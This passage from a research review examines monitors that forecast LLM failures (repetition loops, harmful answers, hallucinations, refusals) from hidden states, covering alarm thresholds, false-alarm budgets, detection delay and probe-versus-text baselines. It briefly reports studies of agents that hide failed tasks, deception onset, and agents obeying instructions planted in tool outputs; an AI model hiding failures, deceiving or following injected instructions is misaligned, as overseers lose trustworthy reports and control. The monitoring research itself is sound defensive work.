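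A late alarm is still useful for repetition loops. Stopping a Mistral loop after 108 tokens would typically avoid about 97% of the repetition. A late alarm may be less useful for a harmful answer, because the first 108 tokens might contain most of the dangerous instructions.

The results also depend on where the onset is placed. If a loop's first cycle is 150 tokens long, moving the onset from the start of that cycle to the first repeat turns an alarm that was 108 tokens late into one that is 42 tokens early. The false-alarm budget matters even more. With a budget of 1%, the frozen probe's median alarm came 38 tokens late on Apertus, 250 on Llama and 300 on Mistral.

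### What adapters add

De Negri and colleagues also trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weights of the layers below the probe. The adapters change the hidden states to make the coming loop easier for a linear probe to detect. The probe alone needs almost no extra compute, but the adapters must not change what the model writes, so the adapted layers have to run a second time for each token.

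At the same layer as the frozen probe, the adapters had a large effect on warning coverage and a small one on the early-warning rate:

| Model | Warning coverage, frozen | Warning coverage, adapted | Early-warning rate, frozen | Early-warning rate, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 19% | 52% | 66% | 70% |
| Llama | 9% | 49% | 59% | 66% |
| Mistral | 3% | 15% | 26% | 31% |

The early-warning rate depends only on the first alarm, so extra flags don't raise it if the response already had one before the onset. Many of the new flags fall long before the loop starts. On Apertus, the share of tokens flagged more than 256 tokens before the onset rose from 6% to 35%.

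Flags that far ahead might mean that the model's state already shows that the response will fail, or the probe may be responding only to length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe can do fairly well by flagging long responses. All the probes flag healthy responses more often as the responses get longer.

Comparing responses of similar length helps separate these explanations. On Apertus, the adapted probes flag looping responses long before the loop begins more often than they flag healthy responses at any point in the first 2,048 tokens. This suggests the probes detect something besides length. On Llama, they flag healthy responses just as often if those responses run long enough, so length may explain more of the result.

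A useful control would be an alarm that fires when a response reaches a fixed number of tokens. If only 5% of healthy responses reached that number, the alarm would catch every loop that runs to the maximum response length, and it would fire before any loop that starts later. De Negri and colleagues don't include this baseline, so it's unclear how much of the probes' early warning a token counter could match.

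### Unfamiliar prompts

Two sources, one of competitive programming problems and one of medical questions, appeared only in testing. On these, the frozen probe's early-warning rate fell from 59% to 20% for Llama and from 26% to 12% for Mistral. For Apertus it fell from 66% to 46%, though there were only 24 loops. The probes still flagged at least 96% of loops, but usually after the loop had started.

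I think much of this fall comes from the threshold. The frozen probes' false-alarm rate on the new sources was 0.3%, far below the 5% budget, so the threshold was much stricter there than intended. At a 1% budget on familiar sources, the early-warning rates were 18% for Llama, 8% for Mistral and 43% for Apertus, slightly below the rates on the new sources. If this explanation is right, an operator could recover some of the lost warnings by resetting the threshold on healthy responses from the new source, without collecting any loops.

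The adapted probes did better on average, but their results varied widely. Llama's adapted probe at layer 6 warned before 95% of the loops on programming problems but only 2% of those on medical questions.

### Longer leads in reasoning models

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) report much longer lead times on eight reasoning models. They gave the models problems that tend to cause loops, such as logic puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, and tried to predict when a model would start repeating whole sentences. These loops often follow a run of sentences starting with words like "But" or "Wait", as the model keeps retrying a problem it can't solve.

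Their monitor averages the last layer's hidden states over each sentence, and a linear classifier turns the average into a score x. A running total then accumulates scores above r, the mean score of normal responses:

S(now) = max(0, S(previous) + x − r)

If r is 0.5 and five sentences score 0.4, 1.5, 0.2, 1.3 and 1.8, the total goes 0, 1.0, 0.7, 1.5, 2.8. One odd sentence has little effect on the total, but a sustained rise in the scores pushes it up. The alarm goes off once the total has stayed above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

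The monitor fired before the repetition in 64% to 76% of loops, depending on the model, with an average lead of about 1,300 to 1,870 tokens. It also flagged 24% to 34% of normal responses. A monitor that fired at random on 30% of responses would catch at most about 30% of loops early, so this one does better than chance. But loops are rare on ordinary tasks, so with this many false alarms, most alarms there would be wrong.

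These leads aren't directly comparable with those on Apertus and Llama. Duan and colleagues average only over loops they caught early, so late alarms can't reduce the average, whereas De Negri and colleagues' median includes late alarms. Reasoning traces also tend to be longer, which allows longer leads. The test conditions differed too, as Duan and colleagues always took the most probable token and tested on equal numbers of looping and normal responses.

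Part of the lead may also come from how the start of the failure is defined. Duan and colleagues found that a model often revisits the same ideas in different words before it repeats any text exactly. An alarm during that stage comes before the repeated text, but the model may already be stuck.

### The same problem in hospitals

Hospitals have had similar trouble with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic sepsis model, one of the most widely used systems in the United States, regularly updates a risk score for each patient. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 hospital stays, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They used each patient's highest score, as in the tests on loops, and varied how late a prediction could come:

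| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before doctors ordered related tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

The model's inputs include antibiotics, which doctors may order because they already suspect sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a related test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis early may therefore have come from the doctors' own suspicions.

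Differences in length of stay may exaggerate the fall. The median sepsis patient met the criteria five hours after admission, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. If the analysis kept every prediction for patients without sepsis, they had many more chances to get a high score, which could help explain an AUROC below 0.5. The AUROC of a simpler model that didn't use doctors' orders also fell, though less, from 0.60 to 0.51.

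A newer version of the Epic model does better. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of test to 198,494 hospital visits. Under one common definition of sepsis, AUROC was 0.89, and it was no lower for predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75, still well above chance, for predictions made before the first order for a lactate test.

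A long lead time can also mislead if it is measured from the wrong event. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that an alert can come hours before the recorded onset of a problem but after a doctor has recognised it. A loop alarm would be similar if it came when the model was already repeating the same ideas.

### Harmful answers and lies

De Negri and colleagues leave harmful content to future work. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) report the closest measurement in *Run One, Get Two*. They built a safety monitor called ToRA by adding adapters to the upper half of a small Qwen model, and tested it on the 813 unsafe answers that Kavumba and colleagues also used. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of safe validation responses.

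ToRA's median alarm came 5 tokens after the unsafe content began, compared with 7 for both Qwen3Guard-Stream and SingProbe. At a 1% budget, the delays were about 8 tokens for ToRA, 17 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 12 for SingProbe. At the 5% budget, ToRA flagged 83.6% of the answers. Its first alarm fell inside the marked unsafe passage in 75.6% of all answers, so at most 8% got an alarm before the passage began.

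The monitor detects harm soon after it starts, as expected from training labels that stay at 0 until then. This doesn't show that harmful answers are unpredictable. The test also leaves almost no time for an early warning, because most of these answers are unsafe from the first sentence. The answers with long safe openings in *SingProbe Technical Report* would suit PREWARN better, especially with a monitor trained to forecast harm.

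A test on lies would also need to mark the point where the lie begins. In the study of agents that hide failed tasks, that point could be the step where the agent reports or covers up the problem. The study scored selected parts of each run, so it doesn't show when a monitor running from the first step would have raised its first alarm.

For harmful content, De Negri and colleagues suggest limiting the share of failures missed instead of the share of false alarms, because a missed failure can do more harm. Setting an alarm threshold this way would take many harmful validation examples, which are hard to collect from a model that rarely gives harmful answers.

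## What does an earlier warning cost in accuracy and false alarms?

An earlier warning is usually less accurate, because some of the random choices that decide the outcome are still to come. Real monitors do worse than this limit requires because they check each answer many times, most failures are rare, and a threshold chosen on a few examples without failures may not work on new ones. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a monitor that predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.935 caught only 72% of them with a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm budget.

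### The limit set by sampling

Suppose a prefix has a continuation risk of 30%. A forecaster that has to answer "harmful" or "safe" does best by always answering "safe", which is right 70% of the time. More training data or a better probe can't improve on this, because the choices that decide the outcome come later. In general, the best possible accuracy at a prefix with risk q is the larger of q and 1 − q.

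The limit loosens as the model writes, since each new token settles one of those choices. Here is an invented prompt with an overall risk of 30%:

| Text so far | Share of runs | Continuation risk | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| "I" | 60% | 2% | 98% |
| "Sure" | 40% | 72% | 72% |
| "Sure", then a list of steps | 30% | 92% | 92% |
| "Sure", then a list of warnings | 10% | 12% | 88% |

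The best possible accuracy is 70% before the answer starts. It averages 88% after one token and 95% once the "Sure" runs have split into steps and warnings. This average can't fall as more text appears, but the best possible accuracy on a single answer can. For example, an answer that opens with "I can't help with that" looks almost certain to be a refusal, but becomes less certain if the next word is "but".

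In the same data, stopping a run earlier causes more false alarms. A system that stops every run opening with "Sure" catches 96% of the harmful answers but also stops 16% of the harmless ones, and 72% of its alarms are correct. Waiting for the list of steps lowers the share of harmful answers caught to 92%, but the system then stops only 3% of the harmless ones and 92% of its alarms are correct, although the user may have read the first step by then.

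With a perfect forecaster, the share of alarms that are right equals the continuation risk at the moment of the alarm. An alarm at a risk of 10% is therefore wrong nine times out of ten, and no improvement to the forecaster changes that. Waiting for the risk to rise makes alarms more accurate, but at most one in nine answers with a 10% risk can ever reach 90%, because the current risk is already the average of the risks an answer may have later.

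Sampling limits AUROC too. If half of all prompts lead to harm 30% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, even a forecaster that predicts these risks exactly has an AUROC of only 0.78. A modest AUROC before the first token may therefore be due to random sampling rather than a poor probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a study of maths and coding problems, accounts for this randomness by training probes to predict a model's success rate instead of the result of a single run.

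### How open are real outcomes?

For most harmful prompts, the outcome is nearly certain before the answer starts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens). A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

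At a temperature of 1.0, between 13% and 24% of prompts got more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model. Some of this variation is noise in the judging or the hardware, because 5% to 12% of prompts got more than one label even at a temperature of zero, where a model always takes the most probable token.

For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, a single response matched the verdict from many samples 90.3% of the time. Predicting that verdict for every prompt would therefore be right about 90% of the time. Always predicting a refusal would be right about 80% of the time on these prompts, so a forecaster that uses only the prompt can improve on that by at most about ten points.

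Most of the uncertainty comes from a minority of prompts, many of them about copyright. In 20 runs across the four temperatures, one request for a copyrighted passage got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers, so the best possible guess for that request, a refusal, would be right half the time.

A model can make much of its decision while reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked an agent's preferred action at 98,310 points in its reasoning across 1,276 decisions. The probability of the action the agent eventually took rose from 0.35 to 0.92 before the text first mentioned deciding on an action. At the median, the preferred action stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text stated a decision explicitly, the preference had nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens.

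These were ordinary actions, not misbehaviour, and the measure is what the agent would do if forced to act at that point. The halfway mark can also be identified only afterwards.

Some outcomes change abruptly instead. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found that the mix of possible outcomes can shift sharply partway through a text. *The Point of No Return* (2026) estimates the chance of deception by resampling the rest of the text, and looks for single sentences where that chance jumps by more than 30 percentage points. If the chance goes from 20% to 60% in one sentence, the correct forecast just before that sentence is 20%, and an operator who needs more certainty has to wait.

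### Many checks, few failures

A monitor that checks every token has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy tokens and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 500-token answer is

1 − 0.999^500 = 39%

To raise false alarms on no more than 5% of healthy answers, the detector would have to flag only about one healthy token in 10,000. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster because neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states, so fewer answers are affected. If the amount of clustering is unknown, the false-alarm rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Operators can avoid this problem by setting the threshold from the highest score in each healthy answer, as De Negri and colleagues do.

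False alarms also accumulate when an agent tries a task several times. With a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over 10 independent attempts and 64% over 20.

When failures are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. If 100 of 10,000 answers fail, a monitor that catches 70% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate raises 70 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about one alarm in eight is correct. If only one answer in 10,000 fails, about one alarm in 700 is correct.

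Repetition loops made up about 3% of Apertus's test responses. At a 5% false-alarm budget, the frozen probe flagged all 116 loops, about 77 of them in advance, but also flagged roughly 200 healthy responses. A 1% budget would, if it held, cut the false alarms to about 35, but at most about 50 loops would be flagged in advance.

An operator also has to measure the false-alarm rate, which takes more healthy examples than one might expect. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 23 healthy cases, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is still about 12%, by the same reasoning that required 29 correct predictions in a row to establish an accuracy of 90%. These are the smallest numbers of independent healthy cases that can establish a given rate with 95% confidence, assuming no false alarms at all:

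| False-alarm rate to establish | Healthy cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A case here means an independent task or request. Five hundred tokens from one answer count as one case, not 500.

### From a good score to a usable alarm

Xueping Gao, the author of *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (October 2026), applied these requirements to four monitoring problems. Each monitor in the table combines a probe on hidden states with a classifier that uses the visible text:

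| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at a 5% budget | Caught at a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| An agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
| A web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | no valid threshold | no valid threshold |

The first row is about the prompt, so only the other three are forecasts of behaviour. Another probe on the planted-instruction problem had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual runs but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% budget. The web agent had only 23 healthy calibration cases, too few to establish even a 10% rate.

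The 64% in the first row is partly due to an overly strict threshold. Gao had only 69 healthy prompts for calibration, so he had to set the threshold at the highest healthy score to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was at most 5%. The monitor then flagged only 0.7% of healthy test prompts, and it might have caught more at a true 5% rate. The strict threshold explains less of the problem with refusals, because a probe on hidden states alone still caught only 75% of them at the 5% setting without the confidence requirement.

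A threshold can also produce more false alarms on new data than intended. On the planted-instruction problem, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate flagged 19% to 20% of the healthy test cases. For the main hidden-state probe, a rate this high would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

No monitor for the four problems met Gao's standard for a valid alarm policy. To qualify, a monitor must keep to its budget on test data, catch at least 80% of cases at both budgets, and have enough test cases under a plan fixed in advance. Some operators could reasonably accept less than 80%, but a lower minimum would not qualify the planted-instruction monitor, which exceeded its 10% budget, or the web-agent monitor, which had no threshold to test.

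A training objective that focuses on low false-alarm rates may help. In an exploratory test on refusals, one such objective lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the share of refusals caught at the 10% budget from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. But a version aimed at the 5% budget cut the share caught from 72% to 57%.

### Calibrating a live monitor

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple way to set a threshold with a guarantee. Their monitor receives a safety score at every step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. For calibration, they count each healthy answer once, however many times its score falls too low, so the threshold already takes repeated checks into account. They then choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

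(healthy answers flagged + 1) / (healthy answers + 1) ≤ budget

With 100 healthy answers and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold may flag at most four of them, since 5/101 is just under 5%. This guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, so a particular set can still produce a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 5%.

The stricter version keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. At 95% confidence, the threshold in Gao's calculation can flag only one of the 100 healthy answers. This stricter threshold makes false alarms less likely but catches fewer failures.

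Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on solutions to maths problems, using a separate 7-billion-parameter model to score each step. On average, the monitors flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. A more elaborate method, which trains a model for each step and accumulates evidence in a statistical test, caught more wrong solutions but flagged them much later. The labels don't mark the first mistake, so these results don't show how far ahead of it the warnings came, if at all.

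The calibration can't make up for a weak signal. With false alarms limited to about 30% on Mistral-7B's solutions, monitors using the separate scoring model caught over 90% of the wrong ones. Monitors using only Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra compute, caught about half.

The same method can limit missed failures instead of false alarms, as De Negri and colleagues suggest for harmful content. This leads to more false alarms, especially if the signal is weak. As with conformal prediction, neither limit is guaranteed to hold on unfamiliar data, such as the test cases in Gao's planted-instruction problem.

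### How quickly can a monitor react?

A false-alarm guarantee doesn't show how long a monitor takes to respond. Quickest-detection theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use in quality control, covers both false alarms and delay. It assumes that a stream of measurements follows one distribution until some unknown moment and another afterward. The aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit.

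The standard method, the cumulative-sum rule, keeps a running total that can't fall below zero, as does the loop monitor that Duan and colleagues based on it. Each new measurement adds ln(p₁/p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are its probabilities after and before the change. Suppose a sign appears on 10% of accurate tokens and 50% of false ones. A token with the sign adds ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, and a token without it subtracts 0.59. If the sign is absent, present, present, absent, present and present, the total goes 0, 1.61, 3.22, 2.63, 4.24, 5.85. A threshold of ln(100), or 4.61, keeps false alarms at least 100 tokens apart on average. In this example, it sets off the alarm at the sixth token.

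After the change, each token adds 0.51 on average. No rule can reliably collect 4.61 much faster than that allows, so the shortest possible average delay is about 4.61/0.51, or nine tokens. The general formula is

shortest average delay ≈ ln(tokens between false alarms) / average evidence per token

The shortest delay grows with the logarithm of the average number of tokens between false alarms, so making false alarms rarer should add little delay. Reducing them from one per 100 tokens to one per 10,000 only doubles the shortest delay.

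Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied this theory to hallucinations, meaning claims that the model makes up. The test used 2,700 answers in which people had marked the hallucinated passages. For each token, the detectors received 33 measurements based on the text and on token probabilities, but no hidden states. The measurements contained an estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token, which gives a shortest delay of 1.3 tokens when false alarms are 100 tokens apart. Real detectors took much longer:

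| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 31 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, one token at a time | 18 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a cumulative sum | 12 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector caught the fewest onsets, so the middle column makes it look better than it is. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay of all the tokens left in the answer, the average delays were between 56 and 66 tokens. A typical hallucinated passage lasts about 11 tokens, so even a successful alarm tends to come around the end of the first hallucinated passage.

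The permitted false-alarm rate was also high. An answer in this set has about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 accurate tokens means more than one per accurate answer on average. Alarms before the onset don't count as detections, so the detector may have already fired in some of the answers counted as misses.

Most of the gap from the 1.3-token minimum comes from the recurrent network's score, which used only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of evidence. Recalibrating the score didn't help, and neither did new measurements based on five extra answers per prompt. Itkin suggests that probes on hidden states might separate hallucinated tokens from accurate ones more sharply.

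The minimum delay applies to detecting a failure that has begun, because the theory assumes that the measurements don't change until then. If hidden states change 50 tokens before the failure, the delay runs from that change, so a monitor that needs nine tokens to respond can still give 41 tokens of warning. The theory doesn't limit how early such a change can appear.

So far, hallucination monitors mostly react just after an error begins, even when they use hidden states. In *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, Badu (2026) measured how much each token's hidden state changes from layer to layer and used a small neural network to turn those changes into a risk score. The score crossed its alarm threshold an average of 1.2 tokens after a factual error began. In the example "The capital of France is Zurich", the score rises near "Zurich".

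Badu calls this early warning, although the false claim is already in the text when the alarm is raised. Stopping there can spare the user later text that relies on the error, and it avoided 18.4 further tokens on average. The monitor caught 68.4% of the tokens in hallucinated names and other entities, and 28% of the tokens it flagged were not errors. Its AUROC for whole answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 0.755.

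### Lead time and accuracy across studies

The effect of an earlier warning on accuracy and false alarms is easiest to see within a single study, where the model, labels and test data stay the same. The rows below differ in their units of lead time, outcomes and shares of failing answers, so a higher number in one row doesn't mean a better monitor than in another. "Before" and "after" refer to the onset only where a study marked one.

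| Study | What it predicts | When the forecast or alarm comes | Result | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashok and May | Refusal | Before the answer | Over 90% accuracy when it makes a prediction | Makes one for only 15% to 83% of requests |
| Gao | Refusal | Before the answer | 72% caught at a 5% budget | Flagged only 2.4% of healthy cases in practice |
| Wang and colleagues (ForeSight) | Harmful answer | After one token | 79% caught, 21% false alarms | Only 86 test answers |
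| Ri and colleagues | Refusal | First token of reasoning | AUROC 0.84 to 0.95 | No fixed false-alarm rate |
| Chan and colleagues | Safe answer to a harmful request | From the start to the end of reasoning | F1 rises from about 50 to 75–80 | No ordinary requests |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Harmful answer | From 5% to 100% of the reasoning | AUROC rises from 0.906 to 0.944 | Benign prompts make the task easier |
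| Li and colleagues | Agent hides a failed task | From the first step to the tenth | AUROC rises from 0.51 to 0.80 | Probably few runs last ten steps |
| *AERIC* | Harm about to begin | Within the first 64 tokens | 64% of HarmBench prompts flagged with Qwen3-8B | Only harmful prompts, and no marked onset |
| Huang and colleagues (ProbGuard) | Share of harmful continuations | Ten tokens into the answer | Brier score 0.014 | Only harmful prompts |
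| Kavumba and colleagues | Average harm of continuations | By the end of the first unsafe sentence | 92.6% on time, 4.5% false alarms | "On time" includes alarms after harm begins |
| Duan and colleagues | Reasoning loop | About 1,300 to 1,870 tokens before | 64% to 76% of loops caught early | 24% to 34% false alarms, and late alarms left out of the lead |
| De Negri and colleagues | Repetition loop | Median 172 tokens before (Apertus), 137 before (Llama), 108 after (Mistral) | 66%, 59% and 26% of flagged loops get an early alarm at a 5% budget | Response length may explain part of the signal |
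| Schirmer and colleagues | Wrong maths solution | About halfway through | Over 90% caught at about 30% false alarms (Mistral) | First mistake not marked |
| Badu | Factual error | 1.2 tokens after | 68% of error tokens caught, 72% precision | Scores tokens, not answers |
| Zibakhsh and colleagues | Harmful text | Median 5 tokens after | 84% caught at a 5% budget | Most answers are unsafe from the first sentence |
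| Itkin | Hallucination | 12 tokens after | 24% of onsets caught | One false alarm per 100 accurate tokens |

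## Do hidden states reveal more than the text does?

Hidden states sometimes reveal more than the text does, but the advantage usually shrinks when researchers compare a probe trained on those states with a well-trained text classifier. In one study of logic puzzles, hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning added 0.243 AUROC to a simple measure of the model's confidence, but a fine-tuned text classifier did about as well with the same tokens. Probes for harmful requests can also score almost perfectly by learning the style or vocabulary of their training prompts. Probes still take little compute to run, and in some tests they work on text whose wording misleads simple text classifiers.

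### A fair comparison

A model's hidden states are determined by the text and the model itself, so anyone with a copy of the model can recompute them from the text, apart from small rounding differences. In practice, a probe is useful if it predicts the outcome better, or with less computation, than a classifier that has only the text.

In a fair test, the text classifier gets the same prefix as the probe, trains on the same labels and is scored on the same held-out answers. The text classifier also has to be strong. A language model fine-tuned for the task is much harder to beat than a classifier that counts words.

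If a probe outperforms a language model that wasn't trained on the labels, this doesn't show that hidden states reveal more than the text does. The language model may recognise harm, but it hasn't been trained on how the monitored model tends to behave. The probe has learned this from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, so its advantage may come from the labels rather than the hidden states.

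*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) shows how much a probe's apparent advantage depends on the baseline. Its probe predicted whether misleading shortcuts would affect a model's answers to physics problems. The probe easily beat a language model used as a judge without task-specific training, which had an AUROC of 0.480, slightly worse than guessing. But a predictor fitted to the entropy of the model's output, a measure of the model's uncertainty, reached 0.727. The probe's lead over this predictor was only 0.033, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.141. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the probe missed more cases than the entropy predictor, 71% compared with 64%.

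Beating a guard built for another task is equally weak evidence that hidden states reveal more than the text. ProbGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream, for example, probably came mostly from its forecasting labels. In Chan and colleagues' experiment on reasoning traces, the fine-tuned ModernBERT was the only automated text monitor trained for the task.

An operator who already has a text monitor needs to know what a probe would add. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a direct measure of this called the "black-to-white boost". It is the improvement when a monitor receives the probe's scores as well as the text, and it can be small even if the probe does well alone. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), hidden states improved error detection on multiple-choice questions but added little on another task, where signals from the model's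 output already worked well. Removing some of those output signals could make the hidden states' contribution look larger while making the combined detector worse.

In a moderately strict test, hidden states predicted refusals better than the text of the question did. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied whether three small models refuse factual questions they can't answer or give confident wrong answers. Probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted which would happen. Kazei compared them with four classifiers that used only the question, including its words, length and subject. The probe's accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher than the best classifier's on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points higher on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B the lead was only 2.2 points, which could be noise, though it was 18 to 25 points on two other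 question sets.

The hidden state added at most 3 points when predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B's answer would be correct, again within the noise. Kazei also notes that the comparison slightly favours the probe, because its score is the best from 29 layers and the baseline's is the best from four classifiers. None of the four was a fine-tuned language model, so a stronger text classifier might narrow the gap on refusals.

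A probe on a different model's hidden states can also serve as a baseline. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) separates "public" information, which any model could extract from the question, from "privileged" information about what the answering model knows. If the other model's hidden states predict the answer's correctness equally well, the answering model's probe is probably detecting something about the question.

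### The first 48 tokens of reasoning

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared a probe with several text classifiers on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The main task used artificial logic puzzles, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to mark as true, false or unknown. The model answered every puzzle four times, with random sampling.

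Earlier versions of the experiment used all the reasoning before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER". An audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe might have been checking an answer rather than predicting one. For the new test, Kirin cut the reasoning off at 48 tokens and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion. He chose this cutoff without looking at which answers were correct.

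The probe used hidden states from three layers in each of the four loops, averaged over the prompt and the 48 tokens. "Token confidence" means the average and lowest log-probabilities of those tokens. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether the eventual answer would be correct:

| Predictor | First set (599 puzzles) | Second set (1,164 harder puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.530 |
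| Facts about the puzzle | 0.686 | 0.681 (with token confidence) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on the text | 0.552 | 0.651 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the text | 0.770 | 0.701 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 |

On the first set, adding hidden states to token confidence raised AUROC by 0.243 (95% interval 0.129 to 0.365). The probe also beat a classifier based on word and character counts, which reached 0.641. But DeBERTa, a text model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same tokens, did about as well as the probe on both sets.

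The other fine-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did much worse on the first set. If Kirin had tried only that model, the hidden states would have seemed to contain a lot of information missing from the text. DeBERTa's score was unstable too. When Kirin relabelled each answer by its first conclusion instead of its last, about 4% of the labels changed and DeBERTa fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe reached 0.777. That test had only 29 to 45 wrong answers, so it is hard to tell whether a text classifier failed because the text lacks the information or because the classifier trained badly.

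A probe can also do well by recognising hard puzzles. On the first set, prompt length and the number of proof steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. On the second, Kirin combined token confidence with six facts about each puzzle, including the correct option, which an operator wouldn't have. This baseline reached 0.681, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.734. The gain of 0.053 has a confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain may be zero.

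Kirin also trained probes to rank finished answers by quality. These worked on an ordinary transformer too, so this kind of signal doesn't require looping. In the looped model Ouro-RLTT, the ranking probes on layer 8 picked one of the best answers 40% of the time after the first loop, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% by chance.

### Comparing two answers to the same question

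A probe can reach a high AUROC by detecting how difficult a question is, even if it detects nothing about how an attempt is going. Suppose a model attempts an easy question and a hard one ten times each, and gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A predictor could score every attempt at the easy question 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1 without using the answers.

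Pairing each of the ten correct answers with each of the ten incorrect ones gives 100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 81 pairs and the lower score in one, and the other 18 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.90. But the ties are exactly the pairs where both answers are to the same question, so the predictor does no better than chance at telling correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

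Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question, 0.18 in the example. A predictor that uses only the question always scores 0.5 on these pairs. Comparing answers to the same question is therefore the stronger design, because it holds the request's topic, difficulty and wording constant. Many probing experiments use one answer per question, so λ is zero and even a very high AUROC can't show that the probe detects anything specific to the answer.

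The effect is large in real data. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1 was correct, using only the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that studies of probes on reasoning traces report.

He then recreated a published probe that predicts, after four tokens of reasoning, whether a model will succeed. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's solutions to 128 maths problems, the probe's overall AUROC was 0.849. Among solutions to the same problem, for the 22 problems with enough failures and successes to compare, its AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed around chance at every point he tested up to 512 tokens. A new probe, trained after removing the average difference between problems, reached only 0.556 at 32 tokens.

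The signal in Kirin's puzzles was still present in this comparison. The probe scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect answer to the same puzzle in 74% of the 73 held-out pairs from the second set (95% interval 64% to 83%). The figure for token confidence and the facts about the puzzle was 52%. Because both answers in each pair were to the same puzzle, difficulty can't explain the whole result.

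The two answers to each question still differ in wording, though. The classifier based on word and character counts got 75% of the same pairs right, and DeBERTa got 72%. Both the text and the hidden states may show that the model is rushing. The incorrect answer stated its conclusion first in 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set. The probe got 76% of those pairs right but only 52% of the rest. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result.

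The finding may not extend far beyond these puzzles. On grade-school maths problems, the probe was right in 53% of 253 pairs, and on another version of the model it was right in 57% of 102 pairs. Both confidence intervals include 50%.

The same design would suit refusals and harmful answers, but it needs prompts that lead to different outcomes on different runs. Most harmful prompts in Larsen's tests did not, so researchers would have to sample many prompts repeatedly to find enough pairs. If an operator only needs a monitor that recognises risky requests, a classifier that uses just the prompt might work as well as a probe on the answer.

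### Probes that learn the style of a dataset

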